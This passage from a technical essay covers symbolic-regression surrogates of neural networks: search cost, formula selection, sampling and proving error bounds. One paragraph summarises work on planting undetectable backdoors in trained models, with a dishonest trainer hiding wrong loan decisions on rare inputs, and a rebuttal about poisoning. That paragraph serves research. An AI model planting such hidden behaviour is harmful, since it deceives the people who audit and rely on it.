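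People who want a readable model may also lack the data to train one. A hospital could let outsiders query a network but refuse to share the patient records behind it. The outsiders could fit a formula to the network's outputs, but they couldn't train their own model on the records. This is a weaker reply to Rudin, because the hospital has the records and could train a readable model itself. The outsiders' formula would also be worse, because without the records SLIME has no real neighbours to use, and some of its synthetic points may describe patients who couldn't exist.

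## Whether the search finds a short and accurate formula

A search may return a long or inaccurate formula for three reasons. The network may have no short, accurate formula, the search may have missed one that exists, or the search may have found it but the rule for choosing a formula from the Pareto front selected another. More computing time helps only if the search missed the formula. A user who suspects the selection rule can check the other formulas on the front.

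### How quickly the search grows

Suppose that a formula contains $k$ two-input operations, such as addition, and no constants. Its expression tree then has $k+1$ tips. With $p$ operations and $v$ variables to choose from, the number of possible trees is

$$C_k\,p^k\,v^{k+1}$$

where $C_k$ is the number of ways to arrange $k$ operations in a tree. With four operations available, this gives:

| Nodes in the formula | 2 variables | 10 variables |
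|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,120 | 3.2 million |
| 15 | 1.8 billion | $7.0 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 25 | $2.9 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ |

Many of these trees are the same function written differently, such as $x+y$ and $y+x$, but the growth is still steep. A computer that tested a million trees per second would take 22 years to get through the 15-node formulas in ten variables. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar calculation for the longest equation in a standard set of physics equations. That equation has 40 nodes, and even if the shape of its tree is known, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ ways to label it.

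Ibata and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Virgolin and Pissis that symbolic regression is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast method. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the formula for a particular network is hard to find. But no known method is both fast and certain to find the best formula, so a failed search doesn't prove that no short formula exists.

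Constants make the search harder still. Suppose that the network computes $\sin(5x)$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and evolution has produced the right form, $\sin(cx)$, with $c=3$. The mean squared error is 1. It rises if $c$ increases slightly, so gradient descent lowers $c$, away from the correct value of 5, and stops near 2.4, where the error is 0.82. A formula that always returns 0 has an error of only 0.5, so selection would favor it over the formula with the right form. Starting gradient descent from several values of $c$ helps, but with ten starting values for each constant, a formula with five constants has 100,000 combinations to try.

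The choice of operations affects both the length of the formula and the search. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, used PySR to imitate classifiers whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The usual S-shaped curve for such outputs takes 19 nodes when built from elementary functions, so they supplied a similar curve, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), as a single operation. They supplied only one such curve because PySR tended to keep building on whichever appeared first, even when another would have fitted better.

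### Splitting the problem before the search

Ibata and colleagues reduce the search by first finding out which variables act separately. They train a network of their own design, NestyNet, on the data and examine its derivatives. If $f(x,y)=g(x)+h(y)$, then changing $y$ has no effect on the slope in the $x$ direction, so

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y} = 0$$

If instead $f(x,y)=g(x)\,h(y)$, then

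$$f\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = 0$$

For example, if $f=xy$, the left side is $xy\cdot 1 - y\cdot x$, which is zero. When a test succeeds, the program splits the problem and repeats the tests on each part.

One of their examples is $\mu\sqrt{B_x^2+B_y^2+B_z^2}$, which has four variables. The product test separates $\mu$ from the rest. At every sampled point, the gradient in the other three variables is parallel to $(B_x,B_y,B_z)$, which happens when the function depends on them only through $z=B_x^2+B_y^2+B_z^2$. The program then only has to identify two functions of one variable, and it finds $\mu$ and $z^{0.5}$.

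For parts where this does not work, Ibata and colleagues have a second method, *factorized symbolic search*. It proposes an inner expression and fits families of outer functions to it, such as powers, polynomials and sine waves. A correct inner expression can therefore score well before the search has found the outer function and its constants, which reduces the problem in the $\sin(cx)$ example.

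They tested the methods on AI Feynman, a set of 120 physics equations in the SRBench collection. Without factorized search, the full program recovered all 120 exactly from noise-free data, which they believe nobody had done before. It used 2,000 training points per equation and took a median of six minutes on one processor core. Exact recovery is a stricter standard than MorphingNet's $R^2$ threshold, and there is no exact recovery rate for the real-world data in SRBench 2.0.

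Factorized search on its own shows how much the splitting contributes. Even with exact function values and exact gradients, it recovered only 88 of the 115 equations with up to six variables:

| Variables | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations recovered | 15 of 15 | 34 of 37 | 24 of 32 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 10 |

The equations it missed also tended to be deeply nested, so the number of variables is not the only cause of the decline.

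Noise reduced the full program's recovery of formulas much more. Ibata and colleagues added random errors to the data and compared two rules for accepting a formula. The strict rule rejects any formula that doesn't clearly beat a simpler one on withheld data.

| Noise, relative to the spread of the outputs | Recovered with the looser rule | Recovered with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
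| 0.1% | 105 | 103 |
| 1% | 94 | 91 |
| 10% | 56 | 54 |

A network's outputs contain no such noise, but they don't follow any law exactly either. If a network reproduces a law with an $R^2$ of 0.99, its errors are about as large as the 10% noise. The comparison is rough because a network's errors are not random, but it suggests that even a very accurate network can make the law hard to recover. A formula faithful to the network would also have to reproduce these errors, and there may be no short formula that does.

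The developers produced these results themselves, on equations that suit the method. Physical laws often separate into sums and products, and the program was also given the units of every quantity, which rule out many formulas. The tests also need very accurate derivatives. According to Ibata and colleagues, they become unreliable when second derivatives are off by about 10%. NestyNet's mixed second derivatives were about 1,200 times more accurate than those of ordinary networks with standard training, and 370 times more accurate than those of ordinary networks trained further.

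This limits the method's use on a network that someone else trained. Many networks use ReLU units, which return either zero or their input, so the networks' graphs consist of flat pieces. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the test for a sum would succeed whatever the network computes. An auditor could train a NestyNet to imitate the original network and split the NestyNet instead, but any error in the imitation would carry over into the formula.

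### When the rule rejects the right formula

PySR returns a whole Pareto front, and most users want one formula from it. *SymTorch* gives the score that PySR uses to choose. For formula $j$ on the front, it is

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

where the loss is the error being minimised and $j-1$ is the next simpler formula. The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss for each unit of added complexity, and the highest score wins. Halving the loss with two extra nodes gives a score of 0.35, whether the loss falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

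The following formulas come from one of the graph networks trained on particles. The force falls off as $1/r^2$, so each component should be proportional to a distance divided by $r^3$. The table leaves out constant factors and offsets:

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $m_2\,\Delta x/r^3$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $m_2(\Delta x+\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
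| 18 | $m_2(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $(m_2+0.06)(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

At complexity 18, the score is $\log(0.0260/0.0128)/2$, or 0.35. The next formula adds 0.06 to the mass, which has no physical meaning and hardly reduces the loss, so its score is 0.01. The rule works well here, but the margin is small. If the loss at 18 had been 0.0133, the formula at complexity 16 would have scored higher, although it gives the two directions the wrong relative weights. The score measures only improvement over the previous formula, so a formula that still fits badly can score high.

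*SymTorch* also reports a case where the rule did not select the correct formulas. The developers gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four tasks: adding three-digit numbers, multiplying them, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits. PySR searched for formulas that turn the numbers in each question into the model's answer. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the front, but a longer one scored higher. *SymTorch* concludes that the model is mostly right but makes systematic errors, and that the chosen formulas reveal them.

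The formula for multiplication gives reason to doubt this:

$$x_0x_1 + \frac{x_1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin(x_0)}$$

For most numbers the second term makes little difference. For $484 \times 726$, it lowers the correct answer of 351,384 by about 165, or 0.05%. But at $x_0=132$ the denominator is almost zero, and the result is wrong by more than 80%, however one rounds the printed constants. Nothing about decimal multiplication makes 132 special. The model may have given a very wrong answer for one of the few numbers where the denominator nearly vanishes. One such answer can dominate the squared error, and a formula with a spike there would remove most of that error. Or the sample may not have included these numbers, in which case the spike is an accident of the fit. In either case, the spike would not reflect a systematic error in the model's arithmetic.

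*SymTorch* doesn't report how well the four formulas fit. A better test would be to give the model new questions and check whether the chosen formula predicts its wrong answers. Until someone does this, the correct formula and a list of the model's mistakes probably describe the model better than the chosen formula does.

The counting result is more likely to be real. The correct formula is a sum of six variables, which takes 11 nodes and only additions, so the search should have found it if the model's answers had followed it. PySR's formula ignores the last two digits, but the model may not. *SymTorch* suggests a link with proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length, but those proofs hardly explain a failure with six digits. There are only 64 six-digit binary strings, so one could test the model on all of them instead of fitting a formula.

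### Layers with thousands of connections

Larger networks have far too many inputs for a direct search, and SMPF's developers ruled out images for a similar reason. *SymTorch* tried to avoid this problem with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. Each of the model's 28 layers contains a feed-forward block that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960, and returns 1,536. *SymTorch* replaced some of these blocks with formulas.

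They first compressed the data with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which forms weighted sums of the original numbers that capture as much of their variation as possible. They kept 32 components of each block's input and 8 of its output. PySR then searched for eight formulas per block, each with up to 32 variables, using a sample of 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

They measured the damage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table gives the increase from replacing blocks with formulas, from compressing their inputs and outputs but still running the original blocks, and from removing the blocks.

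| Blocks treated | Formulas | Compression alone | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

*SymTorch* claims that formulas do better than compression alone at every point, but also that the two raise perplexity by nearly the same amount at most points, so that compression causes most of the damage. These claims seem to conflict. When blocks are replaced together, the first claim is true, but the difference is negligible for up to three blocks and clear from four on, so the second claim holds only for up to three. Neither claim holds across all 28 blocks when they are replaced one at a time. Formulas did worse than compression alone in 14 of them, and in the second block they raised perplexity by 1,982, compared with 4.8 for compression alone. The combined test used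 only the blocks where formulas raised perplexity least.

Compression alone is also a poor measure of how much the compression harms the formulas. With seven or more blocks, it does worse than removing the blocks. A block that receives distorted inputs apparently produces outputs that are worse than none, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The formulas may do better because they respond less strongly to these distortions.

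Comparing the formulas with removal is more useful because it shows how much of a block's function they reproduce. Replacing one block with formulas does about a fifth less damage than removing it, and replacing ten does about half as much damage as removing them. Some of this improvement may come from restoring the block's average output, which the compression method adds back automatically. Comparing the formulas with a version that replaces each block with its average output would show how much the formulas themselves contribute.

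With four blocks replaced, the model processed 9.8% more tokens per second and used 10.7% less memory. The measurements in *SymTorch* support the claim that versions with one to four replacements offer the best available combinations of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. The paper makes this claim for up to seven replacements, but Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the version with five, 14.21, and is 14% faster.

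The formulas are much weaker as explanations. Each of their variables is a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers, none of which has a known meaning. The two compression steps need about 61,000 weights per block, which is far fewer than the roughly 41 million in the original block but still too many to read. Even short formulas would therefore leave most of the calculation in those weights.

### What a reduced input hides

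Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, worked on transformers in a different way. A transformer can turn a text or image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises it. They took embeddings of 768 to 1,152 numbers from existing transformers and used genetic programming to evolve formulas that classify the texts or images from these numbers. The formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each data set, Khorshidi and colleagues ran the search 30 times and chose the simplest result among those close to the best. The F1 score in the table measures classification accuracy, with 1 as the maximum:

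| Task | F1 score | Embedding numbers used | Reported total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 17 of 1,024 | 867 |
| Film review sentiment | 0.979 | 31 of 768 | 12,642 |
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 0.810 | 113 of 768 | 28,915 |
| Objects in small photographs | 0.991 | 76 of 1,024 | 45,331 |
| Matching captions to images | 0.991 | 34 of 1,152 | 46,881 |

Khorshidi and colleagues call these formulas compact and human-readable, but the sizes they report are inconsistent. They define total size as a count of nodes and give median sizes of 15 to 270 nodes for the formulas of individual classes, but two formulas of about 270 nodes would not add up to the total of 46,881. Whichever count is right, only the formulas for digits are short, with a median of 15 nodes and four embedding numbers each.

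Even the short formulas explain only the last step. They show that one embedding number raises the score for the digit 7 and another lowers it, but not what either number measures in the image. They also don't explain the transformer that computes these numbers, which has about 300 million weights for the digits. Khorshidi and colleagues fitted the formulas to the true labels, so the results measure how accurately the formulas predict those labels, not how closely they match a network's outputs.

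Named inputs avoid this problem but may leave information out. Vent and colleagues studied ParticleNet-Lite, a network that examines *jets*, sprays of particles from collisions, and predicts whether a quark or a gluon produced each one. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a random quark jet gets a higher score than a random gluon jet. A guess would score 0.5, and the network scored 0.902. To get a readable formula, they picked seven quantities that physicists already use, trained a small network on these alone, and fitted a formula to the small network:

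$$0.89\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{p^2(C-0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,r + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061$$

Here $n$ is the number of particles in hundreds, $S$ the diversity of particle types, $p$ how unevenly the particles share the momentum, $C$ how energy is spread among pairs of particles, and $r$ a ratio that describes the jet's radial shape. A low score indicates a gluon. The last term inside the brackets shows that a jet with more particles is more likely to come from a gluon, as physicists expect.

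The small network and the formula both have an AUC of 0.874. The drop from 0.902 therefore comes from reducing the input to seven quantities, and the search for a formula added almost nothing to it. Training an unrestricted network on the same seven quantities is a useful way to separate these two causes. But the formula describes the small network, not ParticleNet-Lite, so it leaves out whatever else ParticleNet-Lite learned from the individual particles.

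Some reductions lose less. Vent and colleagues found that five principal components of ParticleNet-Lite's internal numbers still give an AUC of 0.901. These components have no exact physical meaning, although the first closely follows the number of particles. A formula written in them therefore keeps information that the network uses and familiar quantities omit, but it is hard to interpret.

Repeated runs support the choice of quantities much better than any statement about how they combine. Vent and colleagues published five formulas of the same complexity. All five have an AUC of 0.874 and use the same five of the seven quantities, but their structures are quite different. In the formula above, the number of particles contributes a separate term, while in another it multiplies the effects of three other quantities. The formula above also gives a score of 0.95 to any jet with $C$ very close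 to 0.29, whatever its other values, because the denominator is then almost zero. Two of the other formulas have no such point, so it probably comes from the fit and not from the network.

The AUC depends only on the order in which a formula ranks the jets, so formulas with equal AUC values may still give different scores. Any formula that falls steadily as the number of particles rises has an AUC of 0.839. This includes both $17.7/n$ (with $n$ as a plain count) and a curve that fits the corresponding one-input network hundreds of times more closely, although their mean squared errors would differ.

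### Whether a short formula is readable

A short formula can still be hard to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle, 2025) gives an example from pure mathematics. *Kronecker coefficients* are whole numbers that arise in the algebra of permutations. Each depends on three partitions of a number $n$, which are ways of writing $n$ as a sum, such as $6=4+2$. Mathematicians have looked for a general description of these coefficients since 1938, and even deciding whether one is zero is NP-hard.

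Earlier work had assigned each partition a value from 0 to 100, based on how much it differs from the others. Butbaia and colleagues added up the three values for each coefficient and trained a network to predict from this sum, $b$, whether the coefficient is zero. PySR then produced this formula for the network's output:

$$F(b) = \Big[\cos\Big(\sqrt{\cos\big(\sin(\log b^2)^2\big)} + \cos(\log b)\Big)\Big]^3$$

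The prediction is "not zero" if $F(b)$ is at least 0.5, and it is right about 83% of the time. The formula has about 13 nodes, fewer than the force law in the particle experiment, but it is very hard to tell from the formula what happens as $b$ increases.

The answer turns out to be simple. Over most of the range, the prediction changes once, near $b=80$. Butbaia and colleagues got the same accuracy with logistic regression, which for $n=14$ gives

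$$\sigma(7.28 - 0.0855\,b)$$

According to this formula, a coefficient is less likely to be nonzero as $b$ rises, and zero and nonzero are equally likely when $b$ is about 85. The cosines, sines and logarithms are just one way to produce this falling curve with the available operations, and they give no further information about the coefficients. A user who tried a simple model first would not have needed them.

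A better search would not have improved accuracy much either. Butbaia and colleagues put the maximum accuracy of any prediction from $b$ alone at about 85%. A transformer that received the full partitions was right more than 99% of the time for $n$ between 12 and 14. The formula in $b$ does not explain this transformer, which is the model that most needs explaining.

The nested formula also has an error that is easy to miss. For every $n$, at least one partition has the value 0, so using it three times gives $b=0$, where the formula is undefined because it takes the logarithm of zero. At $b=1$, it gives $(\cos 2)^3$, or about −0.07, which predicts a zero coefficient. But for $n=20$, every coefficient with $b$ below about 43.7 is known to be nonzero. Few coefficients have $b$ close to zero, so the error hardly affects the accuracy. The logistic formula gives a probability above 0.99 at both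 points, which a reader can see without a calculator.

Node counts don't reflect this kind of difficulty because a cosine inside another cosine adds no more nodes than two separate cosines. Users can adjust the count or forbid such nesting. When *SymTorch* fitted formulas to the solutions of physical equations, it counted each sine or exponential as three nodes and ruled out a sine inside a sine. A similar ban on nested cosines would have excluded the Kronecker formula.

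## Whether agreement on tested inputs extends to the rest

A surrogate formula, like the Kronecker formula near $b=0$, can be badly wrong on some inputs and still get a good average score if those inputs are rare or missing from the sample.

### Average and worst-case error

The mean squared error and $R^2$ are both averages. The *worst-case error* is the largest gap between the formula $g$ and the network $f$ anywhere in the domain:

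$$\max_x |g(x)-f(x)|$$

A low average doesn't imply a low worst case. On the yacht data, SMPF's formulas matched the neural network with an $R^2$ of 0.993 and an MSE of 0.007, which together mean that the network's outputs had a variance of about 1. Suppose such a formula were perfect except on one input in a thousand. Those inputs would then account for the whole error, and the formula could be wrong on each of them by

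$$\sqrt{\frac{0.007}{0.001}} \approx 2.6$$

That is 2.6 standard deviations of the network's outputs. If the bad inputs are rarer, the errors can be larger, and a test is more likely to miss them:

| Share of inputs with all the error | Possible error, in standard deviations | Chance that 300 random tests include none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.4 | 97% |
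| 1 in 1,000,000 | 84 | 99.97% |

If the test includes none of the bad inputs, the measured $R^2$ is 1. Nothing suggests that the yacht formulas' errors follow this pattern, but the score can't rule it out.

The mean squared error (MSE) limits how common large errors can be. With an MSE of 0.007, the share of inputs with an error above $t$ is at most $0.007/t^2$. So at most 0.7% of inputs can be off by more than one standard deviation, and at most 2.8% by more than half of one. This may be enough for a scientist who wants a rough description of the network.

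The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Abroshan and colleagues fitted an SMPF formula to $\sin(x_1x_2+x_3)$ and got an $R^2$ of 0.902. The target doesn't depend on $x_2$ when $x_1$ is zero, but the formula does, because its only term containing $x_2$, $0.50\sin(0.97x_2+0.01)$, doesn't include $x_1$. With $x_1$ and $x_3$ at zero, the target is always 0, but the formula rises from −0.06 to 0.34 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1. Someone using the formula to find out when $x_2$ matters would get the wrong answer along this edge of the domain.

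A search could minimise the largest error instead of the average. This would help reduce large errors at the sampled points, but the search would still not measure errors at any other point.

### What random tests can establish

Suppose a user tests $n$ random inputs and finds no disagreement. For numerical outputs, the user first has to choose a tolerance, and might count a gap of more than 0.05 as a disagreement. If the formula and the network disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

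$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the formula and the network agree on $n$ inputs drawn at random, the user can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most about $3/n$ of all inputs. A thousand tests without a disagreement give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million such tests. If one test shows a disagreement, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

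The inputs must be ones not used to fit or choose the formula. If the user checks 20 formulas from a Pareto front on the same inputs and picks one that passes, the limit doubles to about $6/n$, because any of the 20 could have passed by luck.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the user sampled. Suppose 1,000 tests from one distribution found no disagreement, but real cases come from another. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common among the real cases as in the tests, the formula and the network disagree on at most 3% of real cases. If the tests left out some kind of input, they set no limit on disagreement for that kind of input.

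Rare inputs can matter a great deal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a held-out sample of applications, but this will miss wrong decisions on applications that are rare in the sampled distribution, which is where a dishonest company would hide them. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that behaviour installed only through the labels of poisoned training data can't be hidden this well.

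### How the choice of inputs changes the score

The same formula can score very differently on different samples. Suppose a network computes $x^2$ and the surrogate formula is $x-\tfrac16$, the best straight-line fit between 0 and 1. On inputs spread evenly over that range, $R^2$ is 0.94. If the real cases all lie between 0.9 and 1, $R^2$ drops to −4.0, mostly because the variance of the network's outputs falls from 0.089 to 0.003, while the MSE rises only from 0.0056 to 0.0151.

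*Uniform sampling* gives every part of the domain the same weight. Alaa and van der Schaar rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and draw points uniformly from the resulting cube. This requires no data and includes unusual combinations of features, which is useful if the network may meet them later. But many combinations may be impossible. Suppose two features never differ by more than 0.1 in the data. The strip where this holds covers 19% of the unit square, so 81% of uniform points describe cases that never occur. With five such pairs of features, only about one uniform point in 4,000 could be a real case. A search that minimises the error on these points will mostly fit the network's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

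*Sampling from the data* avoids this problem. Crabbe and colleagues define the error this way, weighting each squared gap by how common the input is. The resulting score estimates how well the formula will match the network on cases like those already seen, but it gives rare groups very little weight. If 1% of patients have a certain condition, a formula can be wrong about all of them with little effect on its score.

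SMPF's developers use both kinds of sampling. They describe comparing candidate formulas on points drawn uniformly from the domain, but the pseudocode in their appendix uses the training set. On the yacht data, they scored the formulas on the 20% of rows they had held out. The 0.993 therefore measures agreement on yachts like those in the data set, not across the whole range of hull shapes and speeds that the six features allow.

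A third choice is to sample near the *decision boundary*, where a classifier changes from one class to another. A formula with the same boundary as the network puts every input in the same class as the network does, so a formula fitted to points near the boundary should learn what it most needs to know. Luo and colleagues chose this method for SRNet because they considered the outputs at the training points too sparse to represent a classifier fully. Their program finds the range of the training data, draws random points within it, and keeps those with the smallest value of

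$$d(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big|p_k(x)-\frac1C\Big|$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $d=0.8$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $d=0$, meaning the input is on the boundary.

With more than two classes the formula works less well, because $d$ is zero only where all the classes tie. If a network with four classes gives an input the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the input is on the boundary between the first two classes, but $d$ is 1. If a second input has the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first class is clearly the most probable, yet $d$ is only 0.3. The program would keep the second input and might discard the first. The gap between the two highest probabilities would be a better measure, since it is 0 for the first input and 0.2 for the second.

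The measure also compares probabilities, so it doesn't measure distance in the input space. If a network puts every input in one class, as the income network apparently did, the range contains no boundary. The program still returns its 1,000 points, which are the inputs where the network is least certain.

Scores on boundary samples mean something different from scores on real data. SRNet's 75.6% on the mushroom data measures agreement on artificial points that the program selected because the network was uncertain about them. Agreement on real mushrooms could be much higher, because most of them may lie far from the boundary. A score of 100% on 1,000 new boundary points would limit disagreement to 0.3% of such points, but it would not limit how often the formula and the network disagree on real cases. It makes sense to report the two scores separately, because combining them would hide these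 differences.

### Beyond the sampled range

Outside the sampled range, a good fit gives almost no protection. SMPF's formula for the known function $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ is a clear example:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = 0.854\exp\!\Big(-2.438\sin(1.371x_1-0.0318) + \frac{0.684x_2}{0.016x_2^2+0.204x_2+0.426}\Big)$$

The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996. At $x_1=x_2=0.5$, the function and the formula both give 0.37. The table keeps $x_2$ at 0.5 and increases $x_1$:

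| $x_1$ | True function | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 11.6 |

Between 0 and 1, the sine rises steadily, so $-2.438\sin(1.371x_1-0.0318)$ approximates $-3x_1$ fairly well. The sine peaks near $x_1=1.17$ and then falls. Beyond that point, the formula rises while the true function keeps falling towards zero, and at $x_1=3$ the formula's value is more than 50,000 times too high.

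Neither the SMPF paper nor its appendix gives the range of inputs for this test, but both variables probably ran from 0 to 1. Abroshan and colleagues describe the experiment as similar to one by Alaa and van der Schaar, who used that range. The published scores also fit this range. Symbolic metamodeling had an MSE of 0.174 and an $R^2$ of 0.273 on this function, which implies that the function's variance was about 0.24. The variance is 0.235 when both variables run from 0 to 1, and about 46 when they run from −1 to 1.

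Even where both inputs are between 0 and 1, the formula's worst error is much larger than its typical error, which is about 0.03 going by the published MSE. Near $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=1$, the formula is off by 0.12. At $x_1=x_2=1$, it gives 0.23, while the true value is 0.14.

A formula's behaviour outside the range depends on which building blocks the search happened to pick. When the researchers added a third variable to the target, SMPF approximated the same $-3x_1$ with a cubic, $-1.10x_1^3-0.48x_1^2-1.96x_1$. At $x_1=1$ this gives −3.5, close to the correct −3, but at $x_1=3$ it gives −39.9 instead of −9. The cubic falls far too fast and the formula with the sine rises, although both fitted well inside the range. Alaa and van der Schaar found a milder case, in which their method returned a simple power of $x$ for $\sin(x)$. They explain that $\sin(x)$ is close to $x$ between 0 and 1. Further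 out, the sine starts to fall while the power keeps growing.

Because the target was a known function, anyone can calculate the right answer at $x_1=3$. When the target is a network, the user can query it at that point, but its output may be as arbitrary as the formula's if its training data stopped at 1. In that case, agreement between the formula and the network inside the range gives no reason to expect them to agree outside it.

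Luo and colleagues tested SRNet on a domain five times as wide as the training range. From their plots, they judged that LIME stayed closest to the network, which makes sense because LIME fits a new line near each input, including those outside the range. SRNet's formulas diverged from the network's outputs and, in the researchers' view, tended towards the function that the network had been trained on, which they count as better extrapolation. The formulas may predict the real relationship better, but they would mislead a user who wants to know how the network will treat an unusual input.

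A readable formula at least helps the user choose where to test the network. The user can query it at inputs beyond the peak of a sine in the exponent, or where the denominator of a fraction is zero, instead of waiting for a random test to hit one of these points. For example, PySR's formula for the language model's multiplication has a denominator that makes it break down at 132.

### Covering the domain

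The number of points needed to test the whole input space grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten evenly spaced points cover one feature without large gaps, but the same spacing takes 100 points for two features, a million for six, and ten billion for ten. The mushroom data have 22 features, so testing every combination of just their lowest and highest values would take $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, points, while SRNet's search had 1,000.

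Even a fine grid gives no guarantee unless something limits how fast the gap between formula and network can change from one point to the next. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving the input by a distance $s$ never changes the output by more than $Ls$. Suppose that the gap $g-f$ has such a constant, that it is at most $\varepsilon$ at every tested point, and that every input is within a distance $r$ of a tested point. Then for every input in the domain,

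$$|g(x)-f(x)| \le \varepsilon + Lr$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $L=5$ and $r=0.01$, the gap is guaranteed not to exceed 0.06 on any input, tested or not. But the number of tested points this requires grows exponentially with the number of features. One feature between 0 and 1 requires 50 points, while ten such features require $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$, if $r$ limits the difference in each feature separately.

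The user also has to find $L$. The gap's constant is at most the sum of the network's and the formula's. For the network with one input and two hidden units in the first section, the squashing function $\sigma$ never has a slope above $\tfrac14$, so the chain rule gives

$$|f'(x)| \le \frac{|v_1w_1| + |v_2w_2|}{16}$$

If all four weights are 4, the limit is 2. The true maximum slope is usually lower, because the calculation assumes that every unit is at its steepest for the same input. This overestimate grows with each layer, so in deep networks the limit can become too large to use. A user could instead take the steepest slope found in a sample as $L$, but the guarantee would then depend on sampling again. Some formulas have no finite $L$, because they contain a fraction that grows without bound as its denominator approaches zero.

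### Proving a limit on the error

Guaranteeing that a formula stays close to the network on untested inputs requires a method that covers whole regions of inputs. *Interval arithmetic* does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, then $x^2$ is between 0.25 and 0.5625. Applying this to every step of the network and of the formula gives a range for each output. Subtracting one range from the other gives a limit on the gap between the two outputs for every input in the region.

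Take a network with a single ReLU unit, $f(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1)$, and the surrogate formula $g(x)=x^2$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The largest gap is 0.25, at $x=0.5$. Over the whole range, interval arithmetic only shows that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the gap could be as large as 1. Splitting the range into equal pieces improves the limit:

| Number of pieces | Proven limit on the gap |
|---|---|
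| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.32 |

Every limit in the table is correct, but the early ones are loose. Interval arithmetic combines the highest value of the formula with the lowest value of the network, even when they occur at different inputs. In a smaller piece, the two values are closer together, so the limit is tighter.

*Branch and bound* makes the splitting more efficient. To prove that the gap never exceeds 0.3, for example, the program calculates a limit for each piece, sets aside the pieces with limits below 0.3, and splits only the others. The lower half of the range needs no further splitting because its limit is already 0.25. Only the pieces just above 0.5 need several splits. For a problem with many features, the program does the same with boxes instead of pieces.

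An *SMT solver* combines logical reasoning with arithmetic to find an input in this box for which the network and the formula differ by more than 0.3, or to prove that none exists. If it finds one, the user can add it to the data and fit the formula again. ReLU networks suit this approach because they consist of linear pieces. Formulas with sines and exponentials are harder, and a solver may be able to check them only to within a small tolerance.

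The loan example in the discussion of Rudin's dilemma assumed a proven limit, which would hold for every applicant in the box, whether or not anyone has tested a similar one. Proving a limit would also expose errors that sampling misses. For PySR's multiplication formula, a single interval calculation over the three-digit numbers shows that the denominator's range includes zero, so it gives no finite limit on the gap until the user deals with the points around 132.

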